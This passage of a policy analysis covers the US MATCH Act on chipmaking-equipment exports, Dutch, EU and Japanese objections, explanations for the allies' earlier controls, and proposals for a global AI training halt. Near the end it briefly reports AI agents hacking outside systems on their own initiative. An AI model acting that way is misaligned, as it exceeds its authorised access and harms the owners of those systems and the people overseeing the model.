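Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors, five from each party. A similar Senate bill followed on 13 April (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). Its sponsors included Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee.

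Baumgartner's original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gives the administration a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

1. Within 60 days, officials list the equipment and the Chinese fabs to be controlled. They start asking allies for matching controls immediately.
2. Within 90 days, they brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might persuade the allies.
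3. Within 150 days, they either certify that every allied supplier country has matching controls or name those that do not.
4. For the countries they name, they issue American rules covering both the sale and the servicing of equipment.

Officials can extend the 150 days once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply. The text includes no incentives, so an ally cannot tell what side assurance it might get for complying.

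The bill covers all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so it does not use the overlay limit in the Dutch order of 2023. Under a country-wide control, the Lumen could not go to any Chinese-owned fab, even one that makes only older types of chips. Foreign companies' existing factories in China would be exempt.

The bill's second set of controls would apply to particular fabs, including those connected with SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, as well as to Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment. For them, it would restrict practically any item that American law can reach. Under the bill, that includes foreign machines that contain any controlled American content or a chip made using American technology.

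An ally could escape the American rules by adopting its own, but these would need "the same practical effect". Washington could reimpose its rules if the ally later weakened its own. The Dutch could therefore not again adopt a control while keeping the power to decide how strictly to apply it, as they did in September 2024.

### What the committee changed

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to Amuse on X. The committee had first replaced the text with a milder version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Allies would have 240 days instead of 150, and officials could extend this by 60 days. A "presumption of denial" for sales replaced the "policy of denial", so officials could approve a sale if they had a reason. Servicing at the listed fabs would need a licence, but there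 was no explicit policy of refusing one.

The change on servicing may be smaller than it appears. One clause sets a presumption of denial for sales, and the next requires officials to certify each year that they review service applications "under the same standard". If officials read the two together, they would normally refuse service licences as well.

The committee text also lets officials restrict the use of essential American components in a foreign machine instead of claiming authority over the whole product. It names deep ultraviolet light sources as one component to consider. ASML's light sources come from its Californian subsidiary, Cymer. The threat that an American official reportedly made in 2019 also concerned components.

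The Senate version stayed closer to the original. It requires American rules only when diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would materially undermine national security, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

| | House bill as introduced | House committee text | Senate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
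| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence, with a policy of denial |
| Condition for American rules | An ally has not matched | An ally has not matched | An ally has not matched, diplomacy is exhausted and delay is harmful |

With its extension, the Senate version would give allies 240 days, the same as the House committee's text without one.

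The bill as changed by the committee would affect far more Japanese products than one press description suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped etching machines that work at very low temperatures, leaving immersion lithography as the only country-wide ban. But the committee text also includes everything in two entries of the American control list, which cover many deposition, etching and inspection machines.

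### The supporters' case

Supporters of the bill make one argument about Chinese AI chips and another about fair competition.

The first starts from how many machines China has bought. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, though critical of the bill, cites an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 of them, more than double the number at the end of 2023. SMIC uses such machines with multiple patterning to make Huawei's Ascend processors, which are central to China's AI industry. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," chairman Brian Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

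Supporters also argue that controls on individual fabs are easy to get around. A Chinese company can buy a machine for a factory that makes older chips and later move it to an advanced one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), this is why the bill covers whole companies and their affiliates. The argument applies to the Dutch system, because Dutch licensing officers can check who is buying a machine but have much less control over where it ends up.

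However, a ban on new sales might come too late to do much. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Restricting servicing would have more effect, according to the article, because Chinese fabs would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. If that is right, the committee softened the part of the bill that would have had the quickest effect.

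Ending servicing has its own risks. The Hindustan Times article cites a pseudonymous lithography expert who thinks the machines would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff and take the equipment apart. It also reports that only about 40 per cent of the advanced chips made on these machines are usable, compared with the usual 80 per cent. One analyst believes Chinese fabs can't make their chips any smaller with the machines they have. If so, selling them more machines would increase the number of advanced chips they make but wouldn't make those chips any better. An AI developer that needs many thousands of chips would still benefit from the larger supply, so the analyst's view weakens the supporters' case but doesn't refute it.

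The article also raises a cost that supporters rarely discuss. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Without new DUV machines, it could not expand that production, and customers worldwide might pay more.

The fairness argument is the same complaint American companies made in 2022. The Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership* quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, as wanting "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers". In its *STATEMENT*, the Vandenberg Coalition also complains that allied companies can sell and service equipment where American ones cannot, which is accurate about servicing.

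The argument about competition does not justify the ban on immersion lithography, because no American company sells comparable machines, so the case for that ban depends on security alone. But the committee text does address competition elsewhere. It forbids officials to extend the deadline in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

### The projected cost to ASML

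Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, estimated that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+'s November article.

Servicing alone cannot account for a loss of that size. ASML's servicing and upgrades in China were worth about €1.4 billion in 2025, or roughly 4 per cent of its total sales. The estimate makes more sense if it covers immersion sales and servicing together. ASML's 2026 forecast implies about €7 billion of machine sales to China. In 2025 immersion machines made up at least 68 per cent of such sales. Servicing in 2026 might be worth anything from €1.4 billion, as in 2025, to about €2 billion, which is the difference between the forecasts for total and machine sales. The calculation is then:

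- immersion sales: 68% of €7bn ≈ €4.8bn
- immersion sales plus servicing: about €6.2bn to €6.8bn
- 14 to 15% of total sales of €44bn to €45bn: about €6.2bn to €6.8bn

The two ranges agree, although the inputs are too rough for the exact match to mean much. Dassen's percentages are therefore a plausible estimate of what the bill as introduced would cost in a year, although IO+ describes them differently. That would be roughly four to seven times the €1.0 billion to €1.6 billion of sales that ASML probably lost to controls in 2024.

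IO+'s October article also gives figures of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for service revenue and up to $9 billion for all of ASML's Chinese sales. The $9 billion figure is a worst case that includes dry lithography machines, which the country-wide immersion ban would not cover, though the bill could stop their sale to the listed fabs.

All these are gross losses. aktiencheck.de's *ASML Aktie*, an article for German investors, points out that ASML might sell China's freed delivery slots to other customers while machines are scarce. Service income would be harder to replace, because the machines are in China. Investors seem worried but not alarmed. The share price fell by about 6 per cent on one day in late November, partly because of the bill. Another article from the site, *ASML Aktie* (2026), reports that the shares were still up about 35 per cent for the year on 3 December.

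The estimate also leaves out faster competition from Chinese toolmakers. According to Zhang, Dassen argued in October that the bill would speed up their progress. The research firm Bernstein, cited in the Hindustan Times article, estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Their share grew while ASML was selling China record numbers of machines, so continued access to Dutch equipment has not prevented that growth. Moolenaar, by contrast, told Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out.

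### Dutch objections

On 23 June 2026 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, met Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and members of Congress in Washington. In an interview reproduced in The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*, he called it "exceptional" for a Dutch minister to take such concerns to Congress. He accepted the aim of keeping sensitive technology from those who might use it against Dutch security, but insisted that his country must act voluntarily and not under American coercion, saying "that's a matter for us to decide as a country".

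The Dutch position hardened in November. Rutte had wanted any agreement kept out of public view in January 2023, but the government now openly opposed an American bill. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. A week later, foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that the government's focus was on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed".

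IO+ reports that the Dutch government prefers case-by-case licensing to blanket restrictions. Prime Minister Rob Jetten objected that the bill was one-sided and that it would extend American authority beyond American territory. Sjoerdsma also complained that the United States still let companies ship very advanced AI chips to China while demanding more from its allies.

That last complaint was partly justified when he made it, because the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to approved Chinese customers. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped those sales. Congress also intends to pass the MATCH Act with a bill that would block more advanced chips for at least 18 months. If both become law, the Dutch will no longer be able to say that Washington is asking allies for a sacrifice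 it refuses to make itself.

The objection about national authority would remain. It is hard to say how much that objection drives Dutch policy, because the MATCH Act would both cost far more than the controls the Dutch accepted and take away more of their discretion. A member of parliament from the liberal VVD party called the bill "disastrous" for ASML, which is an objection to its cost. Sjoerdsma's demand that action be voluntary would apply even to a cheap restriction. Dutch governments made the same demand in 2022 and then wrote the restrictions themselves. On 3 December 2026, members of the Dutch parliament appealed to Congress to reject the plans, calling them both coercive and economically harmful.

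### European support and possible countermeasures

In late November the Dutch government began gathering support from other European countries, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten to raise MATCH Act and US chip restrictions* (2026). EU trade ministers discussed the bill at a meeting in Brussels, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*, which draws on a South China Morning Post report. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export controls instead of imposing them on one another. He, Sjoerdsma and several other ministers raised their concerns directly with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Greer agreed to keep talking but stressed that the bill had come from Congress.

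France and Ireland expressed support for the Netherlands. The French minister also said the EU would not rush to take a position while Congress was considering the bill. Poland's deputy minister urged both sides to cooperate on China and stop threatening each other. This was more backing than Rutte had in January 2023, but none of these statements committed a government to act.

The second *ASML Aktie* article, drawing on the NL Times, reports that the Dutch want the EU to quickly examine which protective measures it could use. Two existing laws are plausible candidates. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists, and the Commission could try to add the MATCH Act. The anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU restrict trade with a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy.

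Either measure would be awkward to use on ASML's behalf. If the blocking statute covered the MATCH Act, ASML would break European law by complying with the act and American law by refusing. Neither measure would replace the light sources ASML gets from California if the US government cut them off. European countermeasures might still help by making members of Congress worry about retaliation against other American industries.

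ASML could also face penalties in China. IO+'s October article reports that Beijing adopted decrees in 2026 against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. Sjoerdsma has played down the danger of retaliation against the Netherlands, saying after his own talks that Beijing regarded the bill as an American matter. If he is right, the Dutch have a reason not to write the same restrictions into their own law, because China could then hold them responsible too.

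### Japan's position

Much less is known publicly about Japan's response. Eastland's December article lists Tokyo Electron among the companies the bill would affect, but includes no reaction from the company or the Japanese government. The ministers who confronted Greer in Brussels were European. The lack of a reported reaction doesn't show that Japan accepts the bill, since METI settled its 2023 controls with companies in private and may be doing so again.

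Japanese companies have a lot to lose. The Hindustan Times article reports that Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, and ASML got 19 per cent there in the first nine months of 2026. Tokyo Electron also services deposition and etching machines in advanced Chinese fabs, work that the bill would restrict. According to Tom's Hardware, the immersion ban also covers Nikon's NSR-S631E, which SMIC uses along with ASML's machines.

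The bill removes one fear that both governments had in 2023, that if one agreed to controls first, its companies would lose Chinese customers to the other's. An ally that refused to match the American controls would face American rules instead. But this doesn't protect Japanese companies from Chinese toolmakers.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

The MATCH Act might have stalled as a standalone bill. On 12 November 2026 Mast, Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called for Congress to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law. A spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts told Zhang on 25 November that his office expected Congress to attach the act.

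The bills to restrict chip sales had stalled for more than a year, according to the Hindustan Times article, until more lawmakers backed them out of concern that Nvidia had been lax about chips reaching China. That concern also helped the MATCH Act, which advanced alongside the Nvidia measures even though ASML and Tokyo Electron had no part in the controversy.

Eastland reported in early December that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved attaching the bills. People familiar with the talks told her that his was the last approval needed from congressional leaders. The negotiators had also softened the servicing provision, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. The Hindustan Times article says allies would have eight months to comply, which suggests that the negotiators had kept the House committee's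 240-day deadline.

The administration could still object. Amuse on X argues that the MATCH Act would weaken President Trump by fixing in advance what an ally must give up, and that he already has enough leverage to bargain. In 2025, Congress dropped a similar measure on AI chips from the defence bill after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support. Eastland notes that the White House usually lobbies for final changes at the stage the MATCH Act had just cleared.

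In early December the bill was not yet law. Congress had not published the final text of the defence package and was expected to vote around the middle of the month. Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If Trump signed the package at the end of the month with the 240-day deadline intact, the Netherlands and Japan would have until late August 2027 to adopt matching controls, or until late October with the extension.

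## Three explanations of why the two governments agreed

By the end of 2026 the Dutch government had adopted most of the chip controls Washington had asked for and was opposing the next set. Dutch ministers have said that they had their own concerns about China and made their own decisions. Many Dutch business people think the United States forced the decision. The controls may also have done little enough harm for the government to accept them. All three explanations may be partly true, but each leads to different expectations about a global AI training halt.

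| Main reason | When the governments should have acted | What their rules should cover | How they should answer costlier requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concern | Once they understood the danger, whether or not Washington asked | Any machine that helps China make advanced military chips | Accept them if they reduce the same danger |
| American pressure | After an American request or threat | Whatever Washington insists on | Accept them if refusing would cost more |
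| Low price | When their companies could easily bear the loss | Machines with few sales in China | Refuse them once the loss becomes large |

### Shared concern about China

Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said of the talks in November 2022 that the United States "can't simply impose such changes on us", because "the Americans need us too". The quotation appears in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a blog post by Dylan, a Harvard scholar who interviewed former American and Dutch officials. According to Rem Korteweg in Allen's 2023 collection, Dutch policymakers have also made the more modest claim that, given more time, they would have reached the same conclusions by themselves.

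The Dutch had become warier of China by then. Korteweg describes a 2019 government policy paper that was much more critical of China than the previous one, from 2013. In 2020 the government blocked a Chinese takeover of SmartPhotonics, a Dutch chip company. In 2021 China imposed sanctions on a Dutch member of parliament and a senior diplomat. The Dutch military intelligence service mentioned China 96 times in its report for 2022, more often than any country except Russia.

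The Dutch cabinet had also confidentially adopted its own three aims for chip technology, 21 months before Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out the same three in a speech in September 2022. In March 2023 CEPA wrote that Schreinemacher's letter to parliament followed Sullivan's strategy "almost verbatim", and took this as a sign that American pressure was working. The cabinet can't have copied its aims from his speech, but American officials had already lobbied The Hague over EUV machines by the time it adopted them.

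However, these worries did not lead the Dutch to restrict immersion machines. Korteweg finds that members of parliament worried mostly about Chinese investment and dependence on Chinese imports, and much less about what Dutch companies sold to China. The cabinet had its three aims for more than two years before it proposed any control on immersion machines. *EU-U.S. Convergence on China Chip Sanctions* (Nordin, 2023) reports that in late 2022 the Dutch authorities still doubted that a broad American-style ban would be proportionate.

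Nobody can properly test the claim that the Dutch only needed more time, because Washington didn't give them any. The news that SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips with immersion machines came out in July 2022, eight months before Schreinemacher announced the controls. The Dutch might eventually have acted on that news without an American request, but Korteweg thinks it "questionable" that they would have adopted the same rules.

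The scope of the rules also fits this explanation poorly. The 2023 order exempted two older immersion models that can make advanced chips through repeated exposure, and both countries kept letting their companies service machines in fabs known to make such chips. A government worried mainly about Chinese weapons would probably have restricted those fabs first.

### American pressure

Korteweg reports a widespread belief in Dutch business circles that American pressure was the dominant factor. A former American official told Dylan that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Alexander De Croo, then prime minister of Belgium, accused Washington of "bullying" the Dutch, according to CEPA. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the American requests of 2024 as coercion of both allies.

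Dutch business people, former officials and China all have reasons to stress US pressure. The business people may prefer blaming Washington to accepting a security argument against their own exports. The former officials may overstate their own influence, and China would like to divide the allies.

Veselinovič and de Graaff (2026) provide better support in *Geoeconomic Exposure and EU Industrial Policy*, which compares how much the Netherlands and ASML each depended on the United States and China. In 2024 the United States bought 16.5 per cent of the goods the Netherlands exported outside the EU, and China bought 9 per cent. ASML sold more to China, which accounted for 36.1 per cent of its sales, compared with 16 per cent for the United States. A government that cared only about ASML would have had good reason to refuse. But Dutch ministers also had to consider other exporters and the country's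 dependence on American protection, which Veselinovič and de Graaff think outweighed ASML's interest in China.

Dylan concludes from the interviews that the Dutch had little leverage, even though ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines and, as MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* points out, the United States cannot slow China's progress much without allied suppliers. The Dutch could have hurt the United States by withholding EUV machines, but doing so would have wrecked ASML's own business, and none of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. One American official called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. The Americans held back from using it mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because they feared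 that allied companies would design American parts out of their products.

These recollections come from unnamed people, and the Americans among them may want their restraint to look generous. But the timing supports their accounts, since the main Dutch controls all followed American requests.

Reports cited by Dylan suggest that ASML used its temporary Dutch licences to ship 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and another 16 in November. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, complained to ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly reprimanded him that month. By 1 January the Dutch government had revoked part of a licence. It may have had its own reasons to step in, besides the American complaint. In September TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei phone and found a relatively advanced 7-nanometre chip, which SMIC had made with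 DUV machines. According to Dylan, the size of ASML's Chinese sales also surprised the Dutch government.

American officials brought information as well as threats, so acting after an American request doesn't prove that a government was coerced. Rutte reportedly received an intelligence report in Washington in 2019. *Can the EU hold back the great tech decoupling?*, a PubAffairs Bruxelles article that reproduces a Centre for European Reform analysis, uses the word "persuaded" for what Washington did in 2023.

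Pressure also does little to explain why the two governments copied only part of the American rules, or why for two years neither granted the general request to end servicing. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* notes that the Netherlands deviated from American policy several times under Rutte, though only over maintenance and repairs. Dylan's interviews suggest that the allies had room to choose because Washington did not use its strongest tool. Some of the officials regret this, and one said, "I think we probably should have gone all out earlier on."

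*Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, describes much harsher pressure. It claims that Washington used its support for Ukraine as leverage in the negotiations. Officials did discuss Ukraine at the January 2023 meetings, but no other account of the talks includes such a threat.

The Dutch may not have needed a threat. Korteweg writes that unity with the United States is itself a Dutch security interest because of the danger from Russia. Jeff Anderson and Federico Steinberg argue that American influence in Europe depends on the values and norms of the alliance, according to Georgetown University's summary of their academic article. A government might therefore agree to its protector's request in order to stay on good terms, even if nobody has threatened it.

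### A low price

The argument that the two governments agreed because it would cost them little is based on the costs that officials and companies expected and on what the controls exempted. No minister has publicly given this reason. Both governments predicted limited effects, and ASML told investors it expected no material effect. Clingendael's *Technological De-risking in Netherlands-China Relations* describes the Dutch controls as mainly restricting the most advanced lithography machines and some second-tier ones.

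Outsiders were less sure that the losses would be small. In March 2023 Marc Hesselink, an analyst at the bank ING, calculated that the new rules could affect 10 per cent of ASML's worldwide sales in the worst case, according to CEPA. China had provided about 14 per cent of ASML's sales in 2022, so the worst case would have put most of its Chinese business at risk. Dutch ministers had less reason to expect large losses, because they were writing the list of controlled machines themselves and could leave out the older ones.

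The later boom in Chinese orders can't explain the January 2023 agreement, because nobody knew then how large it would be. But it may explain why the Dutch accepted more controls in 2024. According to Dylan, China's share of ASML's immersion sales was 26 per cent in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. ASML was selling more to China than ever when the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the two older models in September 2024.

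ASML also helped to limit what the Netherlands lost by agreeing. Veselinovič and de Graaff write that the company set up its first government affairs team and lobbied in The Hague, Brussels and Washington. They credit this work with delaying the controls and suggest that it helped lead to Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion Dutch programme announced in 2024 to strengthen the chip industry. It is doubtful that Beethoven was compensation for the controls, because ASML had also been complaining about limits on skilled migration and overcrowded infrastructure around Eindhoven, and much of the money was for housing, transport and education there.

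The low cost of the controls can explain why the two governments didn't refuse, but not why they acted, since having no controls would have cost even less. Concern about cost does explain the scope of the Dutch rules well, because the exemptions protected the products that earned the most in China.

It also fits the fact that resistance grew as the requests became costlier. The request to limit servicing caused "dismay" in the Dutch government, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles, and the MATCH Act, which could cost ASML several times as much as the earlier controls, led to open opposition. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes a similar problem in CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. The expansion of its controls weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. The Dutch have objected to further expansion but have not withdrawn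 any of the controls they adopted.

Earlier concessions may also have led to more restrictions than the Dutch expected. Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist and former policy head of the Volt party, told IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* that the original arrangement on EUV machines left ASML free to sell its older DUV machines. No published document confirms this. If she is right, Washington later asked the Dutch to restrict sales it had agreed to allow, which gave them reason to doubt that the next exemption would last.

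### Where the evidence cannot separate them

In January 2023 the Dutch government was worried about China, under American pressure, and able to keep the costs low. Any of these could have been the deciding factor, so the agreement itself is poor evidence of which one was.

Public statements are weak evidence of why the two governments agreed, because ministers had to look independent at home and found it useful to look coerced in Beijing. Dylan notes that when the United States claimed authority over the two older ASML models in October 2023, the Dutch could blame Washington for the lost sales, which gave them some protection from Chinese retaliation.

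Dutch complaints about American chipmaking machines fit a security explanation and a commercial one equally well. Dylan describes a longstanding Dutch concern that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese fabs manage without EUV. IEP@BU writes that Washington restricted etching technology only after Dutch companies complained. The American machines were undermining the EUV ban, but a company that had lost sales while American companies kept theirs would also have had reason to complain.

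Servicing is a better test because the three explanations should have led to different decisions. Security concerns and American pressure both gave the governments good reason to ban servicing at fabs that made advanced chips, and US officials had reportedly threatened to use the foreign direct product rule. Neither government imposed a general ban, which counts against both explanations in their simple form. But cost does not clearly explain the decision either. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrades in all of China in 2025 roughly equaled the sales it probably lost to the controls in 2024, and a ban limited to advanced fabs would have cost less.

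Washington never carried out its threat over servicing, which may be the main difference from the case of the two older ASML models. It did apply its own law to those models, and the Dutch adopted a matching control within a year. This suggests that the Dutch took American law more seriously once it was in force, although two cases are too few to establish a rule.

The evidence suggests that the Dutch acted when they did largely because of American requests, but that the expected cost had more influence on how far they went. Their own worries about China made the controls easier to justify, but probably would not have led to them in 2023.

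### Does Japan need a different explanation?

Kazuto Suzuki's chapter in Allen's collection contains the best-known statement of the Japanese position. He writes that Japan, as an ally, "has no choice but to support" American policy on China, though it must also look after its own economy. This is weaker evidence of coercion than the quoted words suggest on their own, because Suzuki gives the alliance as the reason and also describes a general consensus in Japan that the controls were necessary for national security.

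These two reasons overlap much more for Japan than for the Netherlands. China is the main military power in Japan's region, and Japan relies on American forces to deter it. Helping Washington limit China's military technology therefore both reduces the danger to Japan and strengthens the alliance. For the Dutch, Russia is the greater danger. Korteweg writes that they do not see the challenge from China as the Americans do, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, finds no clear, unified EU position on whether China is a threat. The Dutch were giving up sales to China partly to keep American support against Russia.

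Commercial losses mattered in Japan too. *Towards a Chip-Alliance?* (Bruni and Carrozza, 2023) cites an estimate that China accounted for about 33 per cent of sales of Japanese-made chipmaking equipment. Suzuki says officials adjusted the controls to keep them from conflicting too much with Japan's interests. Yet Japan's controls covered most of the deposition equipment on the new American list, more than one would expect from a government interested only in limiting those losses.

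Suzuki also sees an advantage for companies. A Japanese firm that chose to give up Chinese sales would have had trouble justifying the decision to shareholders, but a government rule meant it didn't have to. He advises Japan to become "strategically indispensable" by improving technologies that other countries need, so that it can better resist coercion. He does not say that this coercion would come only from China.

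Shared concern therefore probably explains more of Japan's decision than of the Dutch one. The evidence for this is thin, however, because it comes largely from one scholar, and Japan's later behaviour looks more like the Dutch record. When Washington asked for wider restrictions in 2024, Global Times wrote that both countries had answered with "soft resistance". The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the phrase fits how both governments handled servicing.

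### The sanctions on Russia

Both governments had accepted larger sacrifices a year before the chip agreement. According to CEPA's *Export Controls*, the United States and its allies coordinated a comprehensive ban on selling Russia dual-use technology, such as chips and telecommunications equipment, after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Netherlands acted through the EU, which imposed its first major restrictions within days even though all 27 members had to agree. By contrast, the Dutch controls on immersion machines took effect fifteen months after an American official reportedly asked for them.

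That speed is a useful comparison for the claim of shared concern, because it shows that the Dutch and Japanese governments did not need months of visits from American officials when they were convinced of an immediate danger. But a war in Europe is far more urgent than the possibility that China might use better chips in future weapons.

The cost was also much more visible to the public. In May 2022 Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, cut off the Dutch trader GasTerra for refusing to pay in roubles. The Netherlands had to find other suppliers, and that September it opened a floating terminal for liquefied natural gas at Eemshaven. Dutch consumer prices that month were 14.5 per cent higher than a year earlier. Sanctions caused only part of this increase, because energy prices had begun rising before the invasion and Russia itself reduced supplies. But the Dutch government kept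 supporting sanctions while households were paying far more for energy, so a low cost was clearly not a condition for every decision of this kind.

Still, both countries protected supplies they could not easily replace. From December 2022, the EU banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude oil, but it did not ban Russian natural gas. Japan froze Russian assets, restricted exports and began to phase out Russian coal, but it stayed in Sakhalin-2, an oil and gas project in Russia's Far East. Two Japanese trading companies, Mitsui and Mitsubishi, owned 12.5 and 10 per cent of it. Russia supplied about 9 per cent of Japan's LNG, nearly all from this project.

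Shell, which held 27.5 per cent of Sakhalin-2, announced within days of the invasion that it would leave. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told parliament on 31 March that Japan would not. In June President Vladimir Putin ordered the project transferred to a new Russian company and made the foreign shareholders apply to keep their stakes. The Japanese government encouraged Mitsui and Mitsubishi to apply, and Russia approved both applications by early September. Washington accommodated Japan's decision by exempting Sakhalin-2 oil bound for Japan when the G7 countries capped the price of Russian oil that December.

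Sakhalin-2 resembles the exemptions in the chip controls, because Japan joined a restrictive policy but kept the trade it considered most important. But ASML's older machines brought export income to one company and its suppliers, while gas from Sakhalin heated homes and generated electricity in Japan. A government can compensate a company for lost sales more easily than it can replace fuel during a worldwide shortage. Toyota's fear in 2024 of losing Chinese minerals was also about supply.

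## What a global training halt would ask of the two countries, and what it would cost them

No government has formally asked the Netherlands or Japan to support a global training halt. The existing proposals come from researchers, campaigners and one AI executive, and they differ greatly in what they would require of countries that make chip equipment.

### From a six-month pause to a draft treaty

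In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. If the companies refused, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. It asked nothing of countries that make chip equipment. There was little reason to, because a new fab takes years to build, and holding back an ASML machine for six months would not have affected anyone's training until long after the pause had ended.

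Equipment matters more in proposals designed to last. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified how they regulate AI. He argues that chips suit such control because many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of dual-use nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Training would continue under supervision, so the agreement might do little harm to equipment sales.

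The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, wants training to stop. Its 2025 paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, lists ways to intervene in chip manufacturing. Governments could restrict access to EUV machines, inspect fabs, limit their output or shut some down.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team later published a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. People could keep using existing models. The ban might last for decades, until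 researchers knew how to build much more capable systems safely.

Article VI of the draft deals with chip production and has three rules that would affect equipment makers:

- Officials would normally refuse sales of AI chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.
- Sales between member countries, or within one, would need the consent of every member of an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China.
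- The council could cap yearly production of AI chips, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly.

Suppose a South Korean company orders the Lumen, the imaginary Dutch immersion machine, for a fab in South Korea that makes AI chips. Today the Dutch government decides on such exports. Under the draft, either Washington or Beijing could block the sale. Tokyo Electron might need both governments' approval even to supply the chipmaker Rapidus in Japan. That depends partly on important definitions that the draft leaves to an annex nobody has written yet. But SMIC already makes AI chips with immersion machines, so the annex could well cover more than EUV.

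This would take away more national authority than the export controls did. The controls gave Washington influence over what Dutch and Japanese companies sold to China, while the draft would give Beijing a veto over what they sold to American allies. However, the draft's rule on equipment covers sales and transfers and does not mention servicing. Limits on servicing were the one general American request that neither government had granted.

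In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, asked for much less. He urged companies to improve their models more slowly, after AI agents had hacked outside systems on their own initiative. He stressed that this did not mean stopping training (*Anthropic-topman wil ontwikkeling AI-modellen vertragen*, from the Dutch news agency ANP). On 30 November he went further and said the US government should be able to temporarily halt advanced AI development for safety reasons (ANP's *Topman Anthropic waarschuwt voor te snelle ontwikkeling AI*).

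Neither of Amodei's proposals would need anything from the Dutch or Japanese government. But American companies are among the largest buyers of AI chips, so an American halt could reduce orders for chipmaking equipment even if no one consulted either government.

### Where consent would matter

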